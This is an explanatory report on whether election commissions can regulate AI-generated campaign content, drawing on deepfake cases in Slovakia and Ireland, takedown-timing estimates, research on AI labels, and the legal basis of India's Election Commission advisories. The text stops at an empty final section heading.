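# Can election commissions, rather than legislatures, govern the use of AI in campaigns?

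## What is an election commission, and what would it have to do to govern AI in campaigns?

An election commission is a public body that runs elections or regulates the parties and candidates who contest them. Depending on the country, it may be an independent agency, a court, or a regulator that oversees only campaign finance. Since about 2023, as tools for generating speech, images and video became cheap enough for any campaign to use, several commissions have told parties what they may do with AI, often before their parliaments had passed any law on it. Some sent letters asking parties to use AI responsibly, while others wrote rules that carry penalties.

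ACE Project, an online encyclopaedia of election administration, lists five essential tasks for an election commission: deciding who may vote, receiving and checking nominations, conducting the poll, counting the votes and tabulating them. None of these concerns what candidates tell voters. A country may assign oversight of campaign messages to the commission, to another body, or to nobody in particular, so a commission that sets out to govern AI in campaigns may lack the mandate to do so.

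*Who Organizes Elections?*, from the ACE Project, sorts electoral bodies into independent, governmental and mixed models, according to their distance from the government. The independent model is now the most common worldwide, according to political scientists van Ham and Lindberg. For campaign AI, it is more useful to sort these bodies by their power over parties, which gives four main types. India's Election Commission is an independent commission, which the constitution separates from the government and which runs national and state elections. Brazil's Superior Electoral Court is an electoral court, whose judges both organise the vote and decide disputes over it. The US Federal Election Commission is a party-balanced finance regulator. It polices money and advertising in federal races but runs no polling stations, and no more than three of its six members may come from one party. New Zealand's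 Electoral Commission is mainly an administrative and advisory body, which runs parliamentary elections and advises on the electoral law that parliament writes. Britain's Electoral Commission falls between the American and New Zealand types, since it enforces the laws on donations and political advertising but does not make them.

### How campaigns use AI

Synthetic content is text, images, audio or video made or substantially altered with AI. Most of the worry is about deepfakes, which are synthetic content that realistically shows a person saying or doing something they did not.

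The best-known case involved voice cloning. In January 2024, a robocall imitating President Joe Biden's voice told Democrats in New Hampshire not to vote in the state's primary. PolitiFact reported that the street magician who made the recording said it took 20 minutes and cost $1. Candidates also clone voices with permission. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives several examples from India. That same month, a Tamil party released a speech in the voice of its late leader. Other campaigns cloned a candidate's voice and matched the lip movements to it, so that one speech could reach voters in several languages, including ones the candidate had never learned.

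Among campaign uses of AI, fabricated video of a rival draws the most complaints. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg 2026) describes an ad that the Republican Ken Paxton ran in the 2026 Texas race for the US Senate. In it, an AI-generated version of the Democratic candidate, James Talarico, wrote in a Bible with a crayon and delivered an invented monologue on God and gender. Outside groups make such ads too. By PolitiFact's count, Citizens for Sanity posted six AI-generated ads mocking Talarico within several days. In Ireland's 2025 presidential election, a fabricated video showed Catherine Connolly, the eventual winner, announcing that she was withdrawing and that the vote was cancelled.

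Some campaigns use AI in ways that few people would call fakery. Indonesia's Prabowo Subianto, a former general accused of human rights abuses, campaigned in 2024 with a likeable cartoon avatar of himself. Satirists put opponents in absurd scenes. An Alabama ad had an AI raccoon claiming to live in a candidate's house. Another ad showed the congressman Thomas Massie in an imaginary romance with two Democratic colleagues, and opened with a notice that it was satirical and made with AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI deepfake ads invade midterm election campaigns*. Many campaigns just want a handshake or a street scene without paying for stock footage. But even scenery can mislead, as when another 2026 ad used AI to enlarge the crowd at a candidate's event.

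Much of the use of AI in campaigns is lawful, and much of it fools nobody. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reviewed every case that WIRED had collected from elections in 2024 and found no deceptive intent in 39 of the 78. Candidates or their supporters had used AI for campaigning in 22 of the cases, and in 19 of those the apparent aim was to improve the material, for instance by translating a speech, rather than to mislead voters. Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues (2025) came to a similar view in *Generative Propaganda*, based on interviews with 72 people in Taiwan and India. They sort AI portrayals of politicians by whether the AI is obvious or hidden and whether the portrayal flatters or attacks, and they use "deepfake" only for the hidden attacks, which were a small part of what they saw. Under their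 scheme, a dubbed speech that the candidate approved is not a deepfake, but a broadly worded ban would cover it because it shows the candidate saying words they never spoke.

Those studies describe 2024, and the volume of AI-generated ads has since grown, at least in the United States. Researchers at the Wesleyan Media Project, who track political advertising, found less than $50,000 of spending on AI-generated ads in the 2024 campaigns. The total for the 2026 midterms was $187 million (Deck, 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*). The Wesleyan figures include any ad that staff could identify as partly AI-made, from a stock scene of a handshake to a fabricated monologue, so they show how common the tool has become but reveal little about how much deception there was.

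A commission therefore has to decide whether to regulate AI or deceit. If it regulates AI, it will put labels (visible or audible notices that AI made or altered the material) on much harmless content and miss deception made without AI. In India in 2024, someone took a video of the opposition politician Rahul Gandhi predicting that the prime minister would not win, and cut out the "not". The edit required no AI, and Kapoor and Narayanan cite a count by the News Literacy Project in which such "cheap fakes" turned up seven times as often as AI content during the 2024 US election. If the commission regulates deceit, it has to rule on what is true, and what is a joke, in the middle of a campaign. Most legislators have tried to compromise. US state laws mostly cover AI content that is "materially deceptive", while Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires those who use AI to make deepfakes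 to disclose it, with an exception for evident satire.

An election commission would also have to find the AI-made material. Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber (2026) point out in *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* that state election boards often lack the technical capacity to monitor what campaigns do with new technology. They tested an off-the-shelf image detector on 340 images that an earlier study had labelled, half of them AI-made, and it agreed with the labels 78.3% of the time. It missed about 56 AI images and wrongly flagged about 18 real ones, roughly one real image in ten. That error rate is acceptable for a researcher estimating averages, but probably not for a regulator ordering a takedown, meaning the removal of a post by the party or by the platform that hosts it.

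### The ladder of instruments

Whatever it chooses to target, a commission needs some instrument to do it with. These run from weak to strong.

| Instrument | Who can issue it | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary code | Parties, platforms, AI firms or civic groups, by agreement | Nothing in law; bad publicity |
| Advisory | Any commission | No penalty of its own; the commission may rebuke the party or turn to some other law |
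| Interpretive rule | A US agency, about a statute it already enforces | The penalty in that statute, if the courts accept the agency's reading |
| Binding rule under delegated power | A commission to which the constitution or a statute gives rule-making power | Whatever penalties the parent law allows |
| Statute | The legislature | Fines, damages or prison, through a court or a commission |

Voluntary codes are easy to ask for. In Britain, the Electoral Reform Society's *Four steps to protect our elections from AI interference* came out of a joint letter from charities and public figures urging the parties to reach an agreement on AI. In India, a group of professional synthetic media creators published their own ethical compact, and one of them, Divyendra Singh Jadoun, began putting a visible watermark on his work.

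An advisory is a written instruction or request with no penalty behind it, and it is the form India's commission has used for AI. The legal standing of advisories is not obvious. India's chief election commissioner, Gyanesh Kumar, said in July 2026 that the constitution, electoral laws and "written instructions" guide everything the commission does, according to *ECI Actions Based on Constitution and Electoral Laws* (2026). Unlike the constitution and the laws, the instructions are written by the commission itself, so a party may well ask why it has to follow them.

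In an interpretive rule, a US agency explains how it reads an existing law without creating any new duty. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telephones and broadcasting, did something close to this after the Biden robocall. On 8 February 2024 it ruled that the 1991 Telephone Consumer Protection Act covers cloned voices in robocalls, and it later fined the consultant behind the call $6 million. The agency did not have to wait for Congress, but it could act only within the limits of the old statute, which does not cover videos on social media.

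A binding rule needs delegated power, the authority a constitution or statute gives a body to make rules with legal force. From outside, it can be hard to tell a binding rule from an advisory, as a case in Pakistan shows. In October 2026, its election commission proposed to prohibit deepfakes of candidates and officials and to make parties disclose AI-generated material. Geo News' *ECP warns political parties against using AI, deepfakes to deceive voters* (2026) presented the move as a warning, while The Express Tribune's *ECP proposes rule amendments to curb AI misuse during polls* (2026) presented it as a change to the rules. Both descriptions fit because a proposed amendment is only a warning until the commission adopts it.

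Statutes rank highest among the rules on AI in campaigns. By June 2026, more than 30 US states had laws on AI-generated media in political advertising, most often requiring labels, according to the law firm Wiley's *AI Restrictions in Political Ads*. Taiwan's legislature went further and made sharing deepfakes of candidates a crime punishable by prison.

The ladder is ordered by legal force, which is not the same as effect. Daepp and colleagues argue that criminal law can deter an identifiable local influencer with a following, but not an anonymous troll network or a content farm abroad. Ordinary law also influenced several of the Indian creators they interviewed, who kept their AI use obvious because they feared defamation suits or arrest. One consultant said of a candidate's portrait, "We purposefully made it more cartoony."

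### Why it matters who writes the rule

Campaigns are short. Voting in India's 2024 general election, held in phases by the commission, ran from 19 April to 1 June. Legislatures move more slowly, and the US Congress is the clearest example. The Biden robocall was in January 2024, but in October 2026, weeks before the midterms, Congresswoman Shontel Brown was still only proposing a federal requirement to label AI-altered video and audio of candidates. State legislatures have been quicker, but the action they had taken by the end of 2025 was spread over the years since 2019. A commission already exists when a new deceptive use of AI appears, and it can in principle write to every party the same week.

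Legislators are also candidates. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that in January 2026 John Cornyn, a sitting US senator, posted an AI-generated video, without a disclosure, that showed Wesley Hunt, a fellow Republican running for the seat, as a "show dog". Talarico had tried to pass a ban on deepfakes before becoming the subject of one. Axios' *An explosion of AI deepfakes is redefining American elections* (2026) reports that disclosure has itself become an election issue, with Democrats promising a federal requirement for campaigns if they won Congress.

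Legislators also have a less obvious conflict of interest. Gueorguieva and colleagues found that incumbents' campaigns produced about 20% less detectable AI content than challengers' did. The gap is small in absolute terms (0.014 on a scale from 0 to 1), but it means that a legislature restricting campaign AI restricts its members' opponents slightly more than its members. Having a commission write the rules avoids that problem but raises another, because unelected commissioners would set limits on political speech.

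### Four tests

Any rule on campaign AI, whoever writes it, can pass or fail on authority, speed, behaviour and fairness.

A rule has authority if it is binding and survives when a party challenges it in court. An advisory is non-binding by design. A statute is binding but could still be struck down, and Gueorguieva and colleagues note that there has been too little litigation over the US state laws to show which uses of AI they cover.

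Speed means enforcing the rules before the vote. The Federal Communications Commission took only weeks to rule on cloned voices, which is fast for a regulator, but the New Hampshire primary was already over. A response to something like the Connolly video may need to come within hours, which is why Britain's Electoral Commission is building a system to alert candidates to significant deepfakes within three hours of posting (Ball, 2026, *UK Election Watchdog Develops AI System to Flag Deepfakes Within 3 Hours*).

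Behaviour, meaning whether parties change what they do, is the hardest of the four to measure. Gueorguieva and colleagues ran AI detectors over the websites, emails and X posts of 12,977 US candidates from 2023 to 2025. The detectors flagged 7.6% of the text samples and 6.1% of the images. The researchers checked 505 of the flagged images on X by hand and found no disclosure on any of them. Candidates running under a state AI law did not use measurably less AI overall, although those in federal races used a little less. These results do not quite show that the laws failed, because most of the laws cover only deceptive content, and only in the last 30 to 120 days before a vote. A campaign could comply fully without any change appearing in the data. With the Indian watermarks, creators did change their behaviour, but fear of defamation law seems to have been a large part of the reason.

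Fairness means applying the rule alike to government and opposition. International IDEA's *Independence in Electoral Management* warns that legal independence does not guarantee this, and the way commissioners are appointed can give parties reason for suspicion. In India, for instance, the prime minister heads the committee that recommends the election commissioners. Applying a rule identically can also affect parties unequally. Republican campaigns and groups accounted for 81% of the AI-made ads that the Wesleyan researchers had identified by 11 October 2026, and 88% of the spending, so a labelling rule that a US regulator enforced neutrally would still have affected mostly one party.

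## How fast must a rule act to matter during a campaign?

Social media posts get most of their views early, so the effect of a takedown depends on how many hours after posting it happens. Researchers describe this pace with a half-life, the time a post takes to get half of its views. If an election commission gets a fake removed within one half-life, it prevents at least half of the views the fake would have received. Removal after four or five half-lives prevents very few.

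### How quickly posts gather their views

Posts have the shortest half-lives on Twitter, now X. Pfeffer, Matter and Sargsyan (2023), in *The Half-Life of a Tweet*, checked the view counts of about 5,000 tweets a thousand times over eleven hours, then again after 24 hours. The median tweet got half of its 24-hour views within 79.5 minutes. The mean was 131.6 minutes, because some tweets circulated for much longer. But the median tweet in a companion sample had only seven views after half an hour, so these figures may not apply to a fake that spreads widely enough to worry a commission.

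News videos have a longer half-life. Sargsyan, Dutta and Pfeffer (2025), in *Half-life of Youtube News Videos*, followed 48,406 videos from 75 countries and found a median of six hours, again counting only first-day views. A quarter of the videos reached half of those views within four hours.

*Measurement and Metrics for Content Moderation* (Edelson, Kovba and colleagues, 2025) tracked likes, shares and comments, but not views, on 2.6 million Facebook posts, mostly from news pages. The median post collected half of this engagement in three hours, and 83.5% of engagement came within 48 hours, according to Northeastern University's *Facebook's content moderation 'happens too late,' says new Northeastern research* (2025). The research group Cybersecurity for Democracy found that about 78% of non-viral Facebook posts reached 80% of their lifetime engagement within a day, whereas viral posts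 took two days.

Figures for short video and messaging apps are scarcer. For *Just Another Hour on TikTok*, Steel, Ruths and colleagues (2025) collected 18.4 million comments on TikTok posts from April 2024. The most common delay between post and comment was just under a day, though frequent commenters typically replied within an hour, and commenting did not drop off sharply for two or three months. Comments are only a rough guide to views, but they suggest that a fake on TikTok circulates far longer than a tweet.

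Content may spread more slowly on WhatsApp too. *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?* (2019) found that, among images that had appeared in at least two groups, about 40% of shares in Brazil and India came more than a day after the image first appeared. But in Pakistan, *A First Look at COVID-19 Messages on WhatsApp in Pakistan* (2020) found that misinformation lasted an average of about seven hours as text and 5.5 hours as an image, from first sighting to last.

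### What a takedown prevents

If a post's views decay exponentially with a half-life of h hours, removing it after t hours prevents a share 2^(-t/h) of its eventual views. Removal after three hours prevents about 21% of views if the half-life is 80 minutes and about 92% if it is 24 hours.

| Half-life | Roughly matches | Removed after 1 hour | After 3 hours | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
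| 80 minutes | Median tweet | 59% | 21% | 0.2% | Almost 0% |
| 3 hours | Median Facebook post | 79% | 50% | 6% | 0.4% |
| 6 hours | Median YouTube news video | 89% | 71% | 25% | 6% |
| 24 hours | Slow sharing, as on WhatsApp | 97% | 92% | 71% | 50% |

The last row is a little generous for WhatsApp. If 40% of shares come after the first day and sharing declines smoothly, its half-life is about 18 hours. A commission can also do the least in this row, because WhatsApp is a closed service and deleting a video from one phone leaves it on all the others.

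Engagement with real posts lasts longer than the formula assumes. At a steady three-hour half-life, a Facebook post would receive nearly all its engagement well before 48 hours, yet Edelson and colleagues found that about a sixth was still to come at that point. Late removal therefore does somewhat more good than the table implies. However, the formula also ignores copies of a post, which reduce the benefit of removing it. Edelson and colleagues estimated that Facebook's removals prevented only 24–30% of the posts' predicted engagement. Most of those posts were spam, so the estimate reflects routine moderation and is of little use for judging what a platform could do for an election.

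Routine moderation can also be very slow. *Audit of takedown delays across social media* (Truong, Kim and colleagues, 2025) estimated delays from records that platforms file under the Digital Services Act, the EU law on platforms' duties, for posts they had removed as illegal in 2024. The average was 6 days on TikTok, 31 on Facebook and 286 on YouTube, where most of the cases concerned copyright. For defamation, probably the nearest category to a fake of a rival candidate, it was 5 days on TikTok and 36 on YouTube. In a simulation of how such posts spread through a network of Twitter followers, removal after an average of less than nine hours cut exposure by 95% or more, but removal after an average of one day cut it by only about 60%.

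Much of the delay comes before anyone complains. Platforms report a median response of under 24 hours after a notice, so a deadline that starts with the notice does not shorten the longest part of the wait. India's commission gives parties three hours from when they learn of a fake, whereas Britain's planned alerts are meant to arrive within three hours of posting. If a fake circulates on Facebook for six hours before anyone flags it, and the party then uses its full three hours, the takedown prevents about 12% of the views, compared with 50% if the three hours had started at posting.

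Tighter deadlines reduce accuracy. Truong and colleagues warn that platforms facing fines will remove lawful posts to be safe. France's Constitutional Council struck down the Loi Avia, which set a 24-hour removal deadline, partly because platforms would have had no time to wait for a judge's ruling. Brazil's electoral court has instead banned some synthetic content outright in the last 72 hours before the vote, when there is least time to correct it.

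### Slovakia, 2023

At 12:05 a.m. on 28 September 2023, two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election, the pro-Kremlin politician Štefan Harabin posted a recording on Telegram, according to the International Press Institute, a press-freedom organisation. In it, voices resembling those of Michal Šimečka, leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, and the journalist Monika Tódová seemed to discuss how to buy votes in Roma villages. The conversation never happened. Kőváry Sólymos (2023) reported in *Slovak election targeted by pro-Kremlin deepfake hoax* that the recording spread on social networks and in chain emails, and that tens of thousands of people heard it.

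The rules in force at the time limited the correction more than they limited the fake recording. Tódová's newspaper and Šimečka both denounced the recording at once, and fact-checkers at the news agency AFP found signs of AI manipulation, according to Wired's *Slovakia's Election Deepfakes Show AI Is a Danger to Democracy* (2023). But Slovakia has a 48-hour silence period before voting, which limited how widely the media could report the rebuttal. Meta's policy on manipulated media was also of little help because it covered faked video but not faked audio.

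Robert Fico's party, Smer, beat Progressive Slovakia by 23% to 18% after trailing it in the exit polls, and some commentators wondered whether a deepfake recording had swung an election for the first time. The exit polls are poor evidence for that, because they ask people how they have just voted. A recording that changed votes should have changed the exit polls too.

The other evidence is thin and points both ways. Tomáš Valášek, Progressive Slovakia's vice-president, said the party's own analysis suggested it had been better at winning undecided voters in the final days, according to a news report archived by the AI Incident Database. *The Mobilising Effect of AI-Generated Misinformation* argues that the recording roused disenchanted voters for Fico, but acknowledges that its analysis is speculative. Many voters were already suspicious. CEDMO, a Central European observatory of digital media,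 found that 53% of Slovaks believed the elections could be manipulated. Separating the recording's effect from the effect of that suspicion would have required surveys from before and after 28 September.

### Ireland, 2025

On Tuesday 21 October 2025, three days before Ireland's presidential vote, a Facebook account named "RTÉ News AI" posted a fake video of Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the race. It imitated a bulletin from RTÉ, the state broadcaster. A fake newsreader announced the withdrawal, a fake Connolly confirmed it, and a fake correspondent said that Friday's vote was cancelled and that her main rival, Heather Humphreys, would win automatically. The Irish Times (2025) reported that the video stayed up for almost 12 hours and drew nearly 30,000 views and nearly 200 shares.

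Ireland's Electoral Commission learned of the deepfake video on Tuesday evening and immediately asked the platforms for an urgent review through channels they had agreed beforehand, according to RTÉ's *Meta removes AI videos spreading Áras election misinformation*. Accounts of the removal differ. RTÉ's *AI-generated deepfake videos target presidential election* dated it to Tuesday, while The Irish Times dated it to Wednesday and said that Meta acted after the Irish Independent contacted it. The Irish Examiner's *'Malicious deepfake'* linked the removal to the commission's concerns. If Meta acted on Tuesday, most of the 12 hours the video was up had probably passed before the commission knew about it, but if Meta acted on Wednesday, it was responsible for more of the delay.

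Assuming a three-hour half-life for Facebook posts, a post gets 94% of its views within 12 hours, so removing the video after 12 hours prevented only about 2,000 more views. Removing it after three hours would have limited views to about 16,000. These figures cover only one copy of the video. X left the video up with a "manipulated media" label, and the Irish Examiner reported tens of thousands of views there too. Similar videos stayed on YouTube until Wednesday.

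By Wednesday, Connolly had called the video a fabrication, asked people to report it instead of sharing it, and complained to the commission. *AI deepfake video disrupts Irish presidential race* (Carey, 2025) quotes her as saying she was "absolutely still a candidate". Her win on the Friday does not show that the video was harmless, because a poll the week before had put her on 38% and Humphreys on 20%. A fake of this kind does its damage by keeping supporters at home, and a lead that size can absorb the loss. Ball reported that Vijay Rangarajan, chief executive of Britain's Electoral Commission, told a panel that a similar video in a British election would "move a significant amount of votes". He may be right, but he had no measurement to support this judgement.

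### Would labels work if every campaign complied?

Neither fake came from someone likely to obey a labelling rule. Most US state laws on campaign AI still require labels, which have the advantage of needing no takedown, since the notice is there from the first view. So it is worth asking what would happen if every campaign complied.

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) tested AI-written messages about public policies on 1,601 people, who saw a label naming an AI author, a label naming a human author, or no label. Of those who saw a label, 94.6% believed it. The AI label did not significantly change how persuasive the messages were, though older participants reacted somewhat worse to it than to the human label (an estimated effect of -3.13, with a confidence interval from -5.80 to -0.46). Full compliance with a labeling rule would therefore tell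 voters who wrote campaign emails and speeches but leave them about as persuasive as before.

Labels have more effect on whether people think something is accurate than on their other responses to it, even when the material is true. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports a survey experiment with 3,861 British adults in which an AI label lowered the perceived accuracy of a text but had limited effects beyond that. Whether the text argued one side or gave both made no significant difference.

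Labels on AI images can also have side effects. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes an experiment in which labels reduced belief in false claims illustrated with AI images, but made participants more receptive to false claims illustrated with human-made pictures and more sceptical of true claims with labelled AI images. Earlier work similarly found that when only some items carry a warning, the others gain credibility. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) notes that this "implied truth effect" persists even after researchers explain the labelling policy to participants. Some experiments could not have detected it, including one discussed in *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), which used only misleading AI images and so could not show how labels affect harmless posts or misinformation with real photographs. The effect could be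 serious in a campaign, because the more consistently honest parties label their material, the more believable an unlabelled fake from someone else may become.

The evidence on whether labels reduce sharing is mixed. In most experiments that ask people what they would do, a label stating only that AI made the content barely changes their intention to engage with it. Labels that warn of potential harm are better at discouraging people from sharing misinformation. However, *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity* (2026) reports that labels disclosing AI content did reduce engagement on TikTok. If the same holds for political posts, campaigns have a reason to leave the label off. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026) raises this risk for disclosure in general.

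The Connolly video is a rough test of how well an AI label works against a convincing fake. Some commenters believed the video even though the account that posted it had "AI" in its name. Viewers needed to know that Connolly was still a candidate and that the vote would go ahead on Friday, and an AI label doesn't include either fact.

Corrections that do supply the facts seem to work better. Users on X write and rate short notes that appear under misleading posts. *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media* (2024) estimated that displaying a note cut a post's further spread by 62% on average, and that total reposts would have fallen by 53.1% if every note had appeared two hours after posting. But reposts had a half-life of 5.75 hours, and only 13.5% of the helpful notes appeared before then. A later study, *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition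 of the Crowd* (2025), found a median wait of 15.3 hours for a first helpful note. With a half-life of 5.75 hours, about 84% of reposts would have happened by then.

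## Are the Indian commission's AI advisories binding?

India's Election Commission has issued three advisories on campaign AI, and none of them names a penalty. The earliest, a letter of May 2024, sets a three-hour deadline for parties. The commission has penalties for other kinds of misconduct, but it is disputed whether it could use them against a party that ignored an AI advisory, and no court appears to have decided the question.

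### What the advisories ask of parties

The commission sent its first letter on 6 May 2024, midway through the general election. Petitioners had gone to the Delhi High Court about deepfakes, and the judges had asked the commission to consider the petitioners' warnings, according to *Synthetic Media in Elections and Politics in India* (Waghre, 2026). The letter, reproduced in full by TaxGuru (2024), told parties to keep deepfakes off their accounts, take down any within three hours of learning of them, and identify and warn the party member responsible. It also told them to report fake accounts to the platform and, if the platform did nothing, to go to the Grievance Appellate Committee, a government-appointed panel that hears users' complaints about platforms.

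Much of the letter repeats existing law. Its clause on deepfakes covers only those that "violate the provisions of extant rules and regulations", and its wider ban on false and misleading information borrows wording from India's rules for internet platforms. The three-hour deadline and the duty to warn staff were new. But as Waghre points out, the commission did not define notice or set up a way of giving it, so a party could dispute when the three hours began.

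On 16 January 2025 the commission shifted its focus from deceptive content to AI content in general. It asked parties to label any image, video or audio that AI had generated or significantly altered, and to put disclaimers in advertisements that used synthetic content. Delhi was about to vote, and police there had just opened a case against the Aam Aadmi Party, which governed the city, over AI-generated videos of the prime minister and the home minister (Joy, 2025, *Delhi Assembly Elections 2025*). The commission's language was mild; it "advised" and "urged", according to Deccan Chronicle's *ECI asks parties to adhere to advisory on labeling synthetic, AI content*, which follows the letter closely.

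The advisory of 24 October 2025, issued two weeks before the state of Bihar began voting, is much more exact. A label must cover at least 10% of the visible area of an image or video, or the first 10% of an audio clip. The caption or metadata must name whoever generated the material. Parties may not misrepresent a person's identity, appearance or voice without consent in a way likely to mislead voters, so a candidate can still approve a dubbed speech if it carries the label. The three-hour limit now runs from when someone notices or reports the material on an official party account. Parties must also keep records of all their AI campaign material, including creators' details and timestamps, for the commission to inspect. *Contaminating level-playing field* (Joy, 2025) quotes the commission as writing that synthetic material "shall bear" a label. *ECI mandates clear labelling of AI-generated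 content in political campaigns* (Business Today, 2025) reports that the commission cited its constitutional authority for these requirements.

Officials have not labelled these documents consistently. The Election Commission of India's press note on its May 2024 letter, *ECI directs responsible and ethical use of social media platforms* (2024), refers to "directions", but training slides from its Delhi office, the Chief Electoral Officer, Delhi's *Social Media fake news and hate speech* (2024), list the same letter as an "advisory". Press reports also differ. Storyboard18's *ECI cracks down on Deepfakes, mandates labeling of AI generated election campaign* (2025) called the October 2025 instructions binding, while Media India Group reported that experts considered them non-binding and that the commission had hinted at penalties later. Whether the documents are binding depends less on their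 label than on the commission's legal power.

### How far Article 324 reaches

Article 324 of the constitution gives the commission the "superintendence, direction and control" of elections. It does not mention campaign speech or penalties, so the commission's claim to power over both rests on how judges have read that phrase.

The leading case is *Mohinder Singh Gill v Chief Election Commissioner* (1978). During the 1977 general election a mob destroyed ballots at a count in Punjab, and the commission cancelled the poll and ordered a new one across the whole constituency. The election statute provided for fresh polls only at individual polling stations. Gill, a candidate who expected to win, called the order arbitrary. The Supreme Court of India held that the commission had the power to make it. The commission must obey any valid election law passed by parliament, but where no such law covers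 the matter, Article 324 is "a reservoir of power" for securing a free and fair election. The judges added that the commission must act in good faith and under the rule of law.

Parliament has passed no law on AI in campaigns, so on this reasoning the commission may act, though how far it may go is less clear. In *A. C. Jose v Sivan Pillai* (1984), the Court rejected the commission's use of voting machines at some polling stations in Kerala because the rules then in force required ballot papers, and it warned that the commission could not use Article 324 to legislate.

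A year later the Court approved commission rules that look a lot like legislation. In *Kanhiyalal Omar vs. R.K. Trivedi & Ors*, Justice Venkataramiah (1985) upheld the Symbols Order, which the commission itself wrote in 1968. The order determines which parties get official recognition, and with it a reserved symbol on the ballot.

The closest precedent for AI labels is probably a case that the Association for Democratic Reforms, a civic group, won in 2002. The Supreme Court ruled that voters were entitled to know about candidates' criminal records, assets and education. No statute required candidates to disclose these things, so the Court told the commission to require it under Article 324. An AI label also informs voters, but a Supreme Court order backed the candidates' disclosures, and an official can reject a nomination if the candidate leaves the form blank. A party faces no similar check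 before it posts on Facebook.

The Court's most recent reading favours the commission. In May 2026 it upheld the special intensive revision, a disputed re-verification of the voter rolls. LiveLaw reported the petitioners' argument that Article 324 could not justify a process that the statute did not recognise, and a party might argue something similar about AI labels. *With Great Deference Comes Great Power* (Dhonchak, 2026) treats the judgment as a case of judicial deference, and *Supreme Court Must Revisit Verdict Upholding SIR* (Benwal, 2026) reports that Abhay Oka, a former judge of the Court, wants it to reconsider the ruling. The ruling may not help the commission much with AI, because Article 324 expressly mentions voter rolls but not AI.

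Article 19 of the constitution also protects speech, which the state may restrict only by "law" and only for listed reasons such as defamation and public order. In *Bijoe Emmanuel v State of Kerala* (1986), the Supreme Court sided with three children whose school had expelled them for not singing the national anthem, because the education department had relied on circulars with no statutory basis. A party could argue that an AI advisory has no statutory basis either. The commission's best reply is that, unlike a government department, it gets its authority from the constitution. That reply seems stronger for a label, which leaves the message up, than for a ban on content.

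### The Model Code of Conduct

The commission's AI advisories also rely on the Model Code of Conduct, its rulebook for campaigns. No legislature has enacted the code, which grew out of one that Kerala tried in a state election in 1960. It applies from the day the commission announces an election until the election process ends. It bars parties from criticising rivals on the basis of "unverified allegations or distortion", which covers many deepfakes. The commission extended the code to social media in 2013.

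Nobody can go to prison for breaking the code itself. A parliamentary committee proposed giving it statutory force in 2013, but the commission has resisted, arguing that an election is over in about 45 days and a court case takes far longer. The laws the commission listed in its May 2024 letter give this argument some support. Section 123(4) of the Representation of the People Act 1951 makes it a corrupt practice to publish a statement about a candidate's character or withdrawal that the publisher believes to be false. An Indian candidate who posted something like the fake Connolly withdrawal could lose the seat, but only through a petition to a High Court after the result.

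### What the commission can do to a party

The commission's formal sanctions are few, and it has seldom used the strongest ones.

| Sanction | Where the power comes from | Use over AI content |
|---|---|---|
| Notice, warning or public censure | Model Code and Article 324 | Unclear, since the commission publishes no breakdown by type of content |
| Temporary ban on campaigning | Article 324 | No known case |
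| Suspension or withdrawal of a party's recognition | Symbols Order | No known case |
| Referral to the police | Criminal law and the Information Technology Act | Police have opened cases over AI videos, though they can do so without the commission |
| Removal of a post through the platform | Information Technology Act and its rules | Used in 2026 |

Campaigning bans show how much depends on the commission's willingness to act. On 15 April 2019 its lawyer told the Supreme Court that it could do little about inflammatory speeches beyond sending notices and advisories and, for repeat offenders, filing a complaint. The judges were unimpressed, and later that day the commission used its existing powers under Article 324 to bar Yogi Adityanath, the chief minister of Uttar Pradesh, from campaigning for 72 hours and the opposition leader Mayawati for 48.

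The commission can impose a heavier penalty under the Symbols Order. A paragraph that it added in 1994 allows it to suspend or withdraw the recognition of a party that defies the Model Code or the commission's "lawful directions and instructions". A party that loses recognition can lose its exclusive symbol, which many voters look for on the ballot. This is the best argument that the AI advisories are binding, because if an advisory is a lawful direction, a party that ignores it could lose its recognition, whatever the document is called.

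But the penalty is hard to use. Suspending a national party over an unlabelled video would be far out of proportion, and the party would certainly go to court. The commission did suspend the National People's Party in 2015, but for failing to file election accounts, which is much easier to prove than deception. The power also covers only recognised parties, so it does not apply to the many registered parties without that status or to anonymous accounts. The Supreme Court ruled in 2002 that the commission generally cannot strike a party off the register for misconduct either.

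Police action over AI material has not depended on the advisories. On the day of the May 2024 letter, the Arunachal Times reported that platforms or users had already taken down deepfakes of politicians and film actors and that complainants had gone to the police. The Delhi case against the Aam Aadmi Party also predates the commission's first request for labels.

Sometimes the commission appears not to have acted. On the eve of voting in Maharashtra in November 2024, the official account of the Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), which governs India, posted audio clips that it presented as leaked conversations implicating a rival. Fact-checkers judged at least three of them to be AI-made. Waghre found no public evidence of any action by the commission, and the posts were still up in January 2026. The commission may have written to the party privately, but a private warning that left the clips online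 for fourteen months would be a weak sanction.

### What the IT Rules require of platforms

The other means of enforcement is the IT Rules, which the government issued in 2021 under the Information Technology Act. Under the Act, a platform that follows the rules is not liable for what its users post, but courts can hold it responsible if it breaks them.

The October 2025 advisory drew heavily on IT law. Two days earlier, the IT ministry had published draft amendments that would require synthetic content to carry a label covering 10% of the visible area, and the commission adopted the same figure for parties. It also told parties that they were responsible for complying with the IT Rules.

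The ministry issued the final amendments on 10 February 2026, and they took effect ten days later, in time for that spring's elections in four states and the territory of Puducherry. They cover computer-generated or computer-altered audio, images and video that look authentic, but not routine edits. Platforms must label such material. The largest must also ask users to declare whether a post is synthetic, and use technical tools to check the answer. When a court or an authorised official orders the removal of unlawful content, the platform has three hours to comply, down from 36.

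The ministry dropped the 10% figure from its final rule, which requires a prominent, easily noticed label but sets no minimum size. A specific size requirement now exists only in the commission's advisory, which lacks the legal force of the ministry's rule.

### Whether the platform rules make the advisories enforceable

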